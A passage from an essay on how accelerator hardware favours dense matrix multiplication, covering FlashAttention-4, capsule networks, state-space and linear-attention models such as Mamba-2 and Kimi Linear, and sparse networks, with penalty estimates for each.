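Much of the recent growth is in number formats that only neural networks are likely to tolerate. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Rubin is less than twice as fast as a B200, a Blackwell GPU, in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, but 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in four-bit training. Designers can also remove capacity. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin at 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers,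 a seventieth of its speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers. A method that depended on integer arithmetic would be at a large disadvantage on this chip, and software could do little to reduce it.

### When attention became the awkward operator

Transformers face the same imbalance. Attention consists of two matrix products with a softmax between them, and the softmax needs an exponential for every score. Nvidia GPUs compute exponentials in a small special-purpose unit. From the H100 to the B200, Nvidia doubled each core's matrix rate from 4,096 to 8,192 operations per clock cycle but left its exponential rate at 16.

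Zadouri and colleagues count the cycles needed for one block of attention with 128 queries, 128 keys and vectors of 128 numbers. The two matrix products take 4 × 128³ operations, or 1,024 cycles on a B200. The softmax needs 128² exponentials, which also take 1,024 cycles. By the same arithmetic, an H100 would need 2,048 cycles for the products and 1,024 for the exponentials. A kernel that did the products and exponentials one after the other would therefore run only 1.5 times as fast per cycle on the B200, even though its matrix unit is twice as fast.

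According to the paper's introduction, exponentials and on-chip memory traffic take 25 to 60 per cent longer than the matrix products. But its cycle counts show equal times in the forward pass, which computes the network's output. In the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, traffic to the small memory inside each core takes 30 per cent longer than the products.

FlashAttention-4 is a kernel that works around these limits. It handles two blocks at a time, so that the matrix unit can process one while other circuits compute the softmax of the second. It also calculates some exponentials on the general multiply-add circuits. To find 2 to the power x, it splits x into a whole number and a fraction. The whole number changes only the exponent bits of the result, which takes a fast integer addition, and a short polynomial approximates 2 to the power of the fraction. The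 polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the exponential unit, but rounding to 16 bits introduces a far larger error. Zadouri and colleagues use this method for only 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials, because it takes up registers, the small stores that hold a thread's working numbers.

The kernel reaches 71 per cent of the B200's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as the version then in cuDNN, Nvidia's library, which has since adopted many of the same techniques and caught up. It is up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language whose compiler generates GPU kernels from fairly short programs. So in 2026 relying on a compiler could still mean a software penalty of 2.7 on one of the most heavily used operators in AI, and an operator that few people use has no specialists to write a faster version by hand.

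Nvidia has also changed the hardware, doubling the exponential rate in the B300, a revised Blackwell chip. Rubin raises the rate to two or four times that of the original Blackwell, depending on the number format, according to Nvidia figures cited in Hu's *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026). Hu used polynomials to approximate other functions that transformers use between matrix products. This made whole training steps 0.3 to 8 per cent faster, so these functions take up fairly little of large models' training time. With polynomials, the final loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) ranged from 0.107 lower to 0.079 higher, but Hu ran only one comparison per function, too few to show that the substitution is harmless.

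Relief from the softmax bottleneck may be temporary, since it returns whenever matrix products get faster. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes this for four-bit formats. Still, specialists rewrote the attention kernel and Nvidia revised the chip within about a generation, while capsule networks never had enough users to prompt either change.

### Routing by agreement

An ordinary convolutional network uses a single number to represent how strongly a feature is present. A capsule network uses a small vector, called a capsule. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and orientation. If someone rotates the picture, the direction should change while the length stays the same. Capsules in one layer represent parts, such as a nose, and those in the next layer represent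 the wholes they belong to, such as a face.

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton published the first working version, CapsNet, in 2017. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it matched the best accuracy of the time with fewer weights than comparable networks, and it was more accurate on distorted digits.

CapsNet uses routing by agreement to decide, separately for each image, which whole each part belongs to. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, set out the procedure. Each lower capsule uᵢ makes a prediction, or vote, about each upper capsule j by multiplying its vector by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ:

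vote: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ

The network then repeats three steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)
2. vⱼ = squash(Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ)
3. bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Step 1 uses a softmax over the scores b to divide each lower capsule's support among the upper ones. Step 2 adds up the votes for each upper capsule, weighted by that support, and "squashes" the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction. Step 3 adds the dot product of each vote and the squashed sum to the matching score, so the score rises when the two point the same way. Suppose a nose capsule starts with equal scores for a face and a car, and so gives each half its support. If the dot product is 1 for the face and 0 for the car, the face's share rises to 73 per cent. If the dot products are the same in the next round, it rises to 88 per cent.

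The votes are small matrix products. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks*, say that a capsule convolution consists of many small matrix multiplications rather than the single large one in an ordinary convolution, so the optimisations in deep-learning frameworks do not work well for it. A programmer can improve the fit somewhat by combining matrices. If a lower capsule votes on 16 upper capsules and every vector has eight numbers, its 16 matrices can be placed side by side to form one 8-by-128 matrix, but this still fills only about 6 per cent of a 128-by-128 array.

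The routing rounds fit the hardware worse. They need exponentials, vector lengths and divisions, and no round can start until the previous one has finished. The weighted sum in step 2 can be written as a matrix product, but it lacks the data reuse that makes matrix products fast. Each vote concerns a single upper capsule in a single image, so the chip uses each number in it for only one multiply-add per step, whereas in attention many queries share the same keys and values. Larger batches do not increase this reuse because every image has its own votes.

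With vectors of eight numbers and three rounds, one vote takes 128 operations to calculate and another 96 to route, so routing accounts for 43 per cent of the arithmetic. If Rubin calculated the votes at its full 16-bit matrix speed and did the routing on its general circuits, which are 31 times slower, the network would take about 14 times as long as dense matrix products with the same number of operations. If the kernel also fetched the votes from memory in every step, it would do about one operation per byte while routing, and the network would take about 90 times as long as the dense products.

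The figure of 14 is a rough estimate of the hardware penalty. Including the exponentials and the poor fit of the small matrices would raise it, and processing two 16-bit numbers per instruction would lower it. The difference between 14 and 90 is a software penalty, at least for layers whose votes fit on the chip.

### What Barham and Isard found

Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google ran into these problems while working on capsule networks. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argue that accelerators favour compilers that optimise a few large, inflexible kernels as far as possible, so people write programs as sequences of calls to them. No accelerator library had a kernel for capsule operations.

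One option was to have a compiler generate a new kernel. Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, and after an hour of searching for a good version, the generated code was still 8 times slower than it should have been. On one kernel, a tool called Tensor Comprehensions overtook a hand-tuned CUDA version after about 17 minutes. But a full model contains many kernels, and a researcher who changes the design has to search again.

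Barham and Isard got their best results in both TensorFlow and PyTorch by rewriting the capsule convolution using operations the framework already had. This meant copying, rearranging and storing about 100 times as much data as the calculation required. On a chip already limited by memory speed, this could make the calculation take nearly 100 times as long.

Whole programs were also hard to optimise. A prepared kernel needs its numbers in a particular order in memory, and developers choose that order to suit the kernel alone. The compilers of the time fixed the order for operators that need a lot of computation, such as convolutions, and added steps to rearrange the data wherever neighbouring operators used different orders, rather than looking for the best arrangement overall. The fixed kernels also held back new programming languages. Barham and Isard wanted to let programmers refer to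 the dimensions of a table by name, such as "height", instead of by position. They found this hard to try with kernels that require a fixed order, and compiler developers had little reason to support it because no existing language used it.

Hooker blames the poor performance of capsule networks on accelerators that are "overly optimized for matrix multiplies", but the slowdowns Barham and Isard measured came mostly from software. An ordinary convolution runs fast on the same chips with a hand-written kernel, so their factor of 8 isn't evidence against the hardware, and neither is the needless copying of data. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) made CapsNet train 2.2 times faster by generating kernels for its unusual layers. Software had therefore slowed the earlier PyTorch version by a factor of at least 2.2. Nobody seems to have directly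 measured how much the hardware slows capsule networks.

### Capsule networks on small problems

Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that capsule networks fail to scale because of the method itself. They trained 121 capsule network architectures on two small datasets, AffNIST (distorted digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). If routing worked as intended, a capsule that represents a part would send its vote to different wholes in different images. They scored how much capsules did this. A capsule that used all its possible targets equally would get a score equal to the number of targets.

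One set of networks was trained to 99.2 per cent accuracy on the distorted digits. Their middle layers had 16 capsules each, and two of these layers scored below 2. Once a capsule was active, its route was largely predetermined, so the computationally intensive routing rounds had nearly the same effect as fixed connections. Routing varied even less on the photographs. Mitterreiter and colleagues also show, by theory and experiment, that the signal that corrects the weights fades as it travels back through the network, so many capsules stop learning.

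One earlier study found that deeper capsule networks were no more accurate than shallower ones and that routing did not improve image classification. Another found that removing the routing made the networks more robust to distortion, even though such robustness was supposed to be a strength of capsules. The best capsule network on ImageNet reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 90 per cent for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

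*Are capsules a good idea?*, an article from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, describes a problem with the idea of parts and wholes. The researcher built a capsule model that draws each MNIST digit from small templates. When a digit was rotated far enough, the model drew it with different templates instead of rotating the original ones. Accuracy fell as the rotations grew, even when the training images included rotations of up to 180 degrees, and another team's capsule design showed the same effect. The researcher accepts that MNIST is a toy problem but argues that this makes the failure more worrying.

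The ImageNet score could partly reflect slow hardware, which limited the number and size of experiments people could run. The other results are harder to explain that way, because they come from networks small enough to train on existing GPUs, and routing did not work as intended even there. In the break-even test, capsule networks had a large p and no demonstrated advantage in a at the scale that mattered. They are good evidence that unusual methods are hard to try, but not that unsuitable hardware kept a better method from succeeding.

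Mitterreiter and colleagues distinguish the idea of capsules from its implementation in CapsNet, and they tested only the implementation. If experiments had needed less compute, someone might have found a version that worked, although several years of negative results on small problems are evidence against this.

### Physics and the bitter lesson

One objection, which applies well beyond capsules, is that dense matrix multiplication owes its position in today's hardware to physics. Moving a number on an electronic chip takes energy, and more energy the further it goes. A method that uses each number many times close to where the chip stores it therefore uses less energy than one that fetches new data for every operation. Dense matrix multiplication allows a great deal of this reuse, and its pattern of access is known in advance. On this view, designers starting afresh would have built similar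 hardware.

The argument is convincing for methods that do little arithmetic per byte, but it doesn't fully explain the ratio on Rubin. The V100 and AMD's MI300X were subject to the same physics and had a ratio of 8, compared with Rubin's 31. Zadouri and colleagues describe the growth of matrix units as a choice to speed up the most important components within a similar budget of power and silicon area. Which components are important depends on what customers run. Nvidia doubled the rate at which its chip computes exponentials in a mid-generation revision, so physics had not fixed it at 16. The physical advantage of reuse also applies to calculations that are not matrix products, such as those on Anton, the simulation machine with the 500-fold speed-up.

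The other objection draws on the "bitter lesson", an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. In an essay on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*, Yazdanbakhsh and his colleague Jan Wassenberg summarise it as the view that methods that scale best with computation will inevitably win. Neural networks have scaled very well, so on this view they won because of their results. If everyone then improves a single kind of hardware, the gains accumulate and new ideas compete on equal terms.

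Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that ideas compete on equal terms only if they reduce to matrix multiplication. They argue that the fit between chips and algorithms reinforces itself, and that researchers turn their problems into chains of matrix products to gain access to decades of optimised software. But nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be reduced to matrix multiplication. The dominance of one approach can also hide the hardware lottery, because no one notices the lack of other hardware until they need it.

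This reply exposes a weakness in the argument from results, because "scales with computation" usually means computation on existing chips. A method with a hardware penalty of 14 gets one fourteenth of the operations for the same money, so its results can look poor even if it uses each operation better. Comparing methods using the same number of operations would remove that bias, but capsule networks have shown no advantage on that measure either.

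Their evidence that better algorithms exist elsewhere is weak. They note that doubling the computing power improves a language model's loss by only about 5 per cent, but an unknown alternative might improve even more slowly. They also point to k-d trees, a way of organising data that sped up searches for similar items roughly 30,000-fold, about as much as four decades of better hardware did. This shows how much a good algorithm can reduce the computation needed for a well-defined problem, but not that the next such algorithm will need a different chip.

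They recommend the fairly modest step of adding more general and programmable circuits to the accelerators that already sell, rather than replacing matrix hardware or putting everything into it. Nvidia once added such circuits to its graphics chips. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg consider this the most difficult route, because nobody supports hardware that has no users, and it can't gain users without support. A competitor can also use the same chip area for more matrix units, and most customers compare chips on the speed of dense networks. General circuits that no large customer needs yet are much harder to justify than the exponential unit's extra capacity, which was added because transformers needed it.

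## State-space models and linear attention

State-space models and linear attention both replace the attention step of a transformer. Like capsule networks, they were slow on accelerators in their original form. Capsule networks kept that form, but researchers found a way to calculate state-space models and linear attention mostly as matrix products, and several large language models now use them.

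### Attention and its recurrent alternatives

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention gives every token three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores each query against the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. A text of T tokens has about T²/2 pairs to score, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much work. To generate text, the model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens (the KV cache) and read them again for each new token.

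Linear attention leaves out the softmax. If Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, then (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV), and KᵀV is a table whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The model can build that table one token at a time:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

oₜ = qₜSₜ

State-space models come from signal processing. For one channel of the input, the recurrence is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

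Here xₜ is a single number and the state hₜ is a list of N numbers. Aₜ sets how much of the old state remains, Bₜ how the input enters the state, and Cₜ how the model reads an output from it. Dao and Gu (2024) showed in *Transformers are SSMs* that state-space models and linear attention overlap. If Aₜ is a single number between 0 and 1, the model is linear attention in which older entries fade, with Bₜ as the key, Cₜ as the query and xₜ as the value.

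With either recurrence, ten times as much text takes only ten times as much work. The drawback is that a recurrent model can use only what its state has kept from the earlier text, while attention can return to any earlier token.

### Mamba's scan

When these recurrences run step by step, the matrix unit is mostly idle. Each step needs the result of the one before, and within a step the chip does only a few operations on each number in the state. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.5 operations per byte, whereas an Nvidia H100 needs about 295 to keep its matrix unit busy. That figure counts the state only once, so a kernel that reads the state from memory and writes it back would reach about half that. Combining requests from many users doesn't raise this ratio, because every user has a separate state.

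In training, the whole text is available from the start, so more of the work can be done in parallel. Early state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step, so programmers could compute the models' outputs as a convolution. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets these values depend on the input, so the model can ignore a filler word or retain a name. This made it much better at language but ruled out the convolution.

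Mamba uses a parallel scan instead. Suppose one step turns h into a₁h + b₁ and the next multiplies by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they turn h into a₁a₂h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single step. The chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in parallel, then merge the results in the same way, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. Writing out all the states would take N times as much space as the input, so Mamba's kernel keeps them in fast on-chip memory and recalculates them for the backward pass.

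A scan still consists of separate multiplications and additions, which must run on the slower general-purpose circuits. Mamba's developers write in the blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* that this limited them to a state of about 16 numbers per channel.

### Splitting the text into chunks

Dao and Gu removed most of this handicap in Mamba-2. A state-space model's outputs can all be computed by multiplying the inputs by one large matrix, much as in attention. This calculation suits the matrix unit, but the amount of computation grows with T², so Mamba-2 uses it only within short chunks of text and passes a state from each chunk to the next.

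A small example has one channel, a state of one number that halves at every step, B and C equal to 1, and the inputs 4, 2, 6 and 8. Step by step, the state is 4, then 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 6 = 8, then 4 + 8 = 12. With chunks of two, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Treat each chunk as if it started from zero. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (½, 1) turns (4, 2) into (4, 4) and (6, 8) into (6, 11).
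2. Find the state at the end of each chunk on the same assumption, which gives 4 and 11.
3. Pass the states along. The second chunk really starts from 4. A third chunk would start from 11 + ¼ × 4 = 12.
4. Add the effect of the true starting state. The 4 fades to 2 and then 1, so the second chunk becomes (6 + 2, 11 + 1), or (8, 12).

The outputs are 4, 4, 8 and 12, as before. In a real model, steps 1, 2 and 4 are matrix products that the chip can do for all chunks at once. Only step 3 is a recurrence, and with chunks of 64 tokens it runs one sixty-fourth as many times as a token-by-token recurrence.

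The chunked form works well only if many channels share a matrix. In Mamba, every channel has its own decay rates, one for each number in its state, so every channel would need a different matrix. Dao and Gu grouped the channels into "heads", usually of 64 or 128, and gave each head a single decay rate. All the channels in a head can then share one matrix, and the chip can use each matrix entry 64 or 128 times.

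Mamba-2's designers also adapted the model to the data centre. GPUs that share a layer have to combine their partial results, and *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV* reports that Mamba needed two such exchanges per layer, while a transformer block needs one. Mamba-2 needs only one per layer because it calculates the parameters A, B and C at the start of the layer.

The new algorithm ran 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's optimised scan and allowed a state at least eight times larger. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a leading attention kernel of the time, at sequence lengths of about 2,000 tokens, and was six times faster at 16,000. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights also outperformed Pythia-6.9B, a transformer more than twice its size trained on the same dataset.

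### What Mamba-2 gave up, and what later models recovered

Dao and Gu described the loss of expressive power in Mamba-2 as slight. *Mamba-3*, a 2026 paper they wrote with Lahoti and colleagues, is more critical. It reports that Mamba-2 gave up some expressivity for faster and simpler training, and that it performs worse than Mamba when both generate text at the same speed. Mamba-2's larger state makes up for the loss, but a larger state also makes each new token take longer to generate.

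Mamba-2 also fails at parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A model can solve it by flipping the sign of its state at every 1, but Mamba-2's positive decay rate can only shrink the state. The original Mamba has the same restriction, so chunking doesn't cause the failure. Mamba-3 treats the state as pairs of numbers that the input can rotate, and half a turn flips the sign. Lahoti and colleagues found that they could apply the rotations to B and C beforehand and leave the chunked algorithm almost unchanged. Mamba-3 solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

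The "multi-input" version of Mamba-3 also uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit unused. It updates the state at each step with a small matrix product instead of a product of two vectors. With four inputs, the chip does up to four times as much arithmetic on nearly the same number of bytes, so generation takes about as long as with Mamba-2, although the training kernels are about half as fast.

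Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives each model's average accuracy on standard language tests, the time an H100 takes for one step of the recurrence when processing 128 texts at once, and the model's score on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Time per step (ms) | FDA score |
|---|---|---|---|
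| Transformer | 55.4 | – | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 0.203 | 23.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8 | 0.257 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 0.156 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 57.6 | 0.179 | 29.3 |

The recurrent models match or beat the transformer on average but do far worse at extracting facts, as expected, because they compress a text into a fixed state. Lahoti and colleagues raised the FDA score to 65.9 by using five Mamba-3 layers for every layer of full attention, though a variant with an extra normalisation step scored only 52.4. They predict that linear layers will mostly be used in such hybrids.

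### The delta rule

Gated DeltaNet, in the table above, belongs to a family of linear-attention models that correct their memory as well as adding to it. Plain linear attention adds every new value to whatever the state already holds. If the state returns 3 for some key and a new token pairs that key with 5, the state will afterwards return 8. The delta rule adds only the difference between the new value and the one the state returns:

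Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜᵀ(vₜ − kₜSₜ₋₁)

With β at 1 and a key of length 1, the state now returns 5.

The correction makes the chunked form harder to compute, because each token's correction depends on the earlier corrections in the same chunk. Finding them all means inverting a triangular matrix, and the usual method goes row by row, which is again a sequence of small steps. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlyWheel*, turned the inversion into matrix products for Google's TPUs. If L is a 4-by-4 matrix with nonzero entries only below its diagonal, L⁴ is zero, so the inverse of I + L is exactly (I − L)(I + L²). They invert 4-by-4 blocks this way, then use the same identity to merge four blocks at a time, first into 16-by-16 blocks and then into 64-by-64 blocks. The whole inversion takes eight rounds of matrix products.

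According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces Gated DeltaNet's single decay rate per head with a separate rate for each dimension of the key. This restores part of what Mamba-2 had given up, and Moonshot's kernels still work in chunks. The restriction to one rate per head therefore came partly from the limits of the algorithms known in 2024.

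### Hybrids in production

Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes a hybrid model that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion weights for each token. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. Compared with a full-attention model trained in the same way, it scored higher on every task the team evaluated, reduced the KV cache by up to 75 per cent, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The cache is smaller because three quarters of the layers have no cache that grows with the context. In one comparison, the full-attention model scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9 and Kimi Linear 51.0. Moonshot ran these tests itself, but it released the weights and kernels, so others can check the results.

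Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B uses the same ratio, with 48 layers of Gated DeltaNet and 16 of full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron family includes hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, even though Nvidia's chips favour dense matrix products more than any other company's. Lahoti and colleagues cite models from Moonshot, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent as hybrids that match pure transformers with much higher efficiency.

The speed advantage depends on the length of the text and on whether the model only processes a prompt or also generates an answer. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, models built on Mamba-2, Mamba-3 or Gated DeltaNet took about a third longer than a transformer of similar size to process a prompt of 16,384 tokens. When the models also generated an answer of the same length, Mamba-3 took a seventh of the transformer's time.

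### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid architecture in its MiniMax-01 and M1 models that included Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. For M2, released in October 2025, it went back to full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

While MiniMax was developing MiniMax-01, its hybrid of linear and full attention looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks the team used and in small experiments. At a larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to connect several separate pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether the result would hold for a still larger model or whether other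 weaknesses remained. Sun adds that harder tasks require far more computing to show a statistically clear difference between two designs.

MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance before it. The team converted a model that had already trained with full attention, and its performance fell as texts grew longer. Sun believes that the attention heads that retrieve earlier information form early in training and are hard to change later. If so, the failure is evidence against converting a model after it has trained with full attention, but only weak evidence about hybrids trained from the start.

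The other reasons concern software. Sun writes that many linear-attention designs are limited by memory speed even in training, and waste much of a GPU unless engineers optimise data movement very carefully. Linear attention should in theory become cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax's serving software lacked good solutions to two problems:

- Many requests begin with the same text. With full attention, a server can store the keys and values and reuse as much of the shared beginning as it needs. A recurrent state summarises everything up to one point, so the server has to save copies at many points.
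- In speculative decoding, a cheap model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the main model rejects some, full attention can discard their keys and values, but a recurrent model has to return to an earlier state.

Sun also lists numerical precision, which is partly a software problem and partly a property of the method. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding than full attention because errors can build up in the state. MiniMax had serious trouble with precision while training M1 by reinforcement learning. Better kernels may reduce the problem, but a method that needs more precise numbers falls further behind as chip designers put most of their new capacity into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Even the fast TPU kernel by Bao and colleagues keeps its state in 32 bits.

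Sun expected all the serving problems to be solvable. *Kimi Linear*, which Moonshot published within days of M2's release, supports that view. It reports that the model's layers needed no change to the caching or scheduling interfaces of existing software. The quality problem is harder to judge. The newer hybrids use a delta rule, which Lightning Attention lacks, so they may avoid its weaknesses. But Moonshot tested a much smaller model than M2, and Sun says the deficits appeared only at larger scale.

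*Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a developer of hybrid models, disputes the popular conclusion that MiniMax had shown efficient attention to be a dead end. MiniMax's later choices support the developer. In May 2026 the company announced that its M3 model would use sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 15.6-fold speed-up in generating text at a million tokens. MiniMax still wanted to avoid the computation that full attention requires, but it chose a method that doesn't have to compress the text into a fixed state.

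### Estimating the penalties

Operation counts give a rough idea of how poorly the chunked form still fits the hardware. If the state, the head and the chunk all have size N, Mamba-2's algorithm needs about 8TN² operations per head for a sequence of T tokens, according to Lahoti and colleagues, and attention needs about 2T²N. Attention therefore does T/(4N) times as much arithmetic. With N at 64 and 2,048 tokens, that is eight times as much, yet the two kernels were about equally fast at that length, so Mamba-2's must have been about eight times slower per operation. At 16,384 tokens, it did 64 times less arithmetic but was only six times faster, which implies that it was about 11 times slower per operation. With N at 128, it would have been about four times slower per operation at 2,048 tokens and five times slower at 16,384.

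Part of this was a software penalty. The original version ran as five separate kernels, and engineers writing for PyTorch later merged them into one that was 1.5 to 2.5 times faster on the same GPUs. The penalty was larger on TPUs, where Bao and colleagues made Gated DeltaNet up to 3.6 times faster than the best existing kernel. For texts of about 8,000 tokens, eliminating data conversion and rearrangement around the kernel gave a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times, and changes inside the kernel gave a further 2.0 to 2.1 times. Immature TPU software had also slowed ordinary attention. Bao and colleagues' attention kernel was up to 4.1 times faster than one existing kernel and up to 1.8 times faster than another.

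Their attention kernel now reaches 81 per cent of the peak of Google's v6e chip. Their Gated DeltaNet kernel, with 48 heads, processes 9.9 million tokens per second on the same chip. Each head needs roughly 180,000 operations per token, not counting the inversion, so the chip does about 86 trillion useful operations per second out of a peak of 918 trillion. The hardware penalty for Gated DeltaNet on this chip is at most a factor of about 11. Some of that penalty probably comes from the small matrices, which give the systolic array little data to reuse, but better software may reduce it.

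When the model generates text, each step of the recurrence does 2.5 operations per byte of memory traffic, on a chip that needs 295 to run at full speed. This is a hardware penalty of about 118-fold compared with dense matrix multiplication. The penalty matters less in practice because full attention also spends most of its time waiting for memory when it generates long texts, and has to read far more data.

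In the break-even test, *a* for linear attention grows with the length of the text while *p* stays roughly constant. A layer with a penalty of 8 therefore passes only on long texts, provided the quality is the same. Developers can also keep most of the model's existing software and use full attention in a quarter of the layers, so the switching cost is small compared with that of a new chip.

Switching to these models is a change within a paradigm. They are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and most of their weights are in dense layers that the switch does not change. They became competitive because researchers found versions that use the matrix unit. This took several years and depended on a mathematical property that many methods lack, which is that two steps of a linear recurrence combine into another step of the same form. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, applies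 a nonlinear function to its state at every step, so its steps do not combine and the chip has to run them one after another. A single LSTM layer can solve parity, but nobody has found an exact way to compute it in chunks.

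## Sparse and spiking networks

State-space models caught up with transformers once researchers had rewritten the state-space computations as dense matrix products. Sparse networks are instead designed to avoid most of the multiplication. Many weights in a trained neural network matter so little that engineers can set them to zero ("prune" them) with little loss of accuracy, and a program that skipped the zeros would do far less arithmetic. Spiking networks are meant to save work in a similar way, since their units are inactive most of the time.

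### Why irregular zeros rarely save time

Unstructured sparsity means removing individual weights wherever they occur in a matrix, such as the smallest 90 per cent of the weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The surviving weights are scattered, so the program has to store the position of each one. If each weight and each position takes 16 bits, the matrix shrinks to a fifth of its original size instead of a tenth. When a model generates text for one user, the time it takes to read the weights limits its speed, so pruning makes it at most five times faster. Storing the positions as a map with one bit for each original weight raises that limit to about six times.

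When the chip handles many inputs at once, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the matrix unit accepts only whole blocks. It could skip a 16-by-16 block only if all 256 entries were zero. If the zeros fall at random, the chance of that is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about one in 500 billion, and the matrix has only 65,536 such blocks. A sparse kernel therefore has to use the slower general circuits. It loses more time there because a GPU reads memory in 32-byte pieces, so fetching a single two-byte number from a scattered position wastes most of the piece. Some rows also keep more weights than others, so the threads that finish early have to wait.

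Specialists have written good kernels for this job. Those that Trevor Gale and colleagues published in 2020 reached 27 per cent of the V100's peak in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or about 4.2 trillion operations per second. In one test they were faster than dense 32-bit multiplication once 71 per cent of the weights were zero, and they made whole models 1.2 to 2.1 times faster. But the V100's matrix unit is rated at 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 30 times the kernels' speed. In the break-even test, pruning 90 per cent of the weights gives *a* = 10, while *p* is about 30, so the sparse version takes about three times as long as a dense product at full speed. A factor of 8 in *p* comes from the hardware, because the matrix unit is that much faster than the general circuits. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from some mixture of memory limits and imperfect code.

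### Hooker's prediction and Nvidia's 2:4 pattern

In 2020, Hooker wrote that hardware and kernels did not support two compression techniques, unstructured pruning and quantization that gives different weights different precision. She thought it "a reasonable prediction" that the next few generations of chips or specialized kernels would support them, because most people agreed that both were worth having.

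She was largely right about number formats. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes accelerators that handle formats from 16 bits down to four, and methods that give each channel or group of numbers its own scaling factor. GPUs also gained support for sparsity, but in a much more restricted form than she had in mind.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, supports a pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two with a two-bit position for each, and the matrix unit uses the positions to pick the matching inputs. Since every group of four requires the same amount of work, no circuit has to wait for another. Nvidia's data sheet lists the matrix unit at 624 trillion operations per second for such matrices, twice its rating for dense ones.

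2:4 sparsity can at most double speed, however many weights are unnecessary, and real gains are smaller. PyTorch developers reported in 2024 that it made the affected layers of a vision model about 1.3 times faster in training, but sped up the whole run by only 6 per cent. It can also reduce accuracy, because if three important weights fall in the same group of four, one of them must be removed.

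Unstructured sparsity is still a poor fit for GPUs in 2026. Patel and Singh write that it promises larger theoretical savings but needs irregular memory access, which general-purpose hardware handles poorly. The obstacle has grown since Hooker wrote. On the V100, a sparse matrix product running with perfect code on the general circuits would match the matrix unit once 87.5 per cent of the weights were zero. On Rubin, whose matrix unit is 31 times faster than its general circuits, about 97 per cent would have to be zero.

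Results on other chips suggest that the problem lies mainly in the GPU. In 2024 a team from Neural Magic and Cerebras pruned 70 per cent of the weights of Llama 2 7B and retrained it until it fully recovered its accuracy on fine-tuning tasks. Skipping 70 per cent of the work could make a program at most 3.3 times faster. The pruned model ran up to 3 times faster on CPUs but only 1.7 times faster on GPUs. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, which keeps memory beside each of its many small cores, closely matched the theoretical speed-up in training. Both companies sold products for sparse models, so they had reason to pick favourable cases, but the order of the three chips is what one would expect from their designs.

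### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models skip as much work as heavily pruned networks, but they skip it in large blocks. Some or all of their layers contain several dense networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores. Mistral's Mixtral model sends each token to two of eight experts, so it uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights for each token. Kimi Linear leaves out 94 per cent of its weights for each token.

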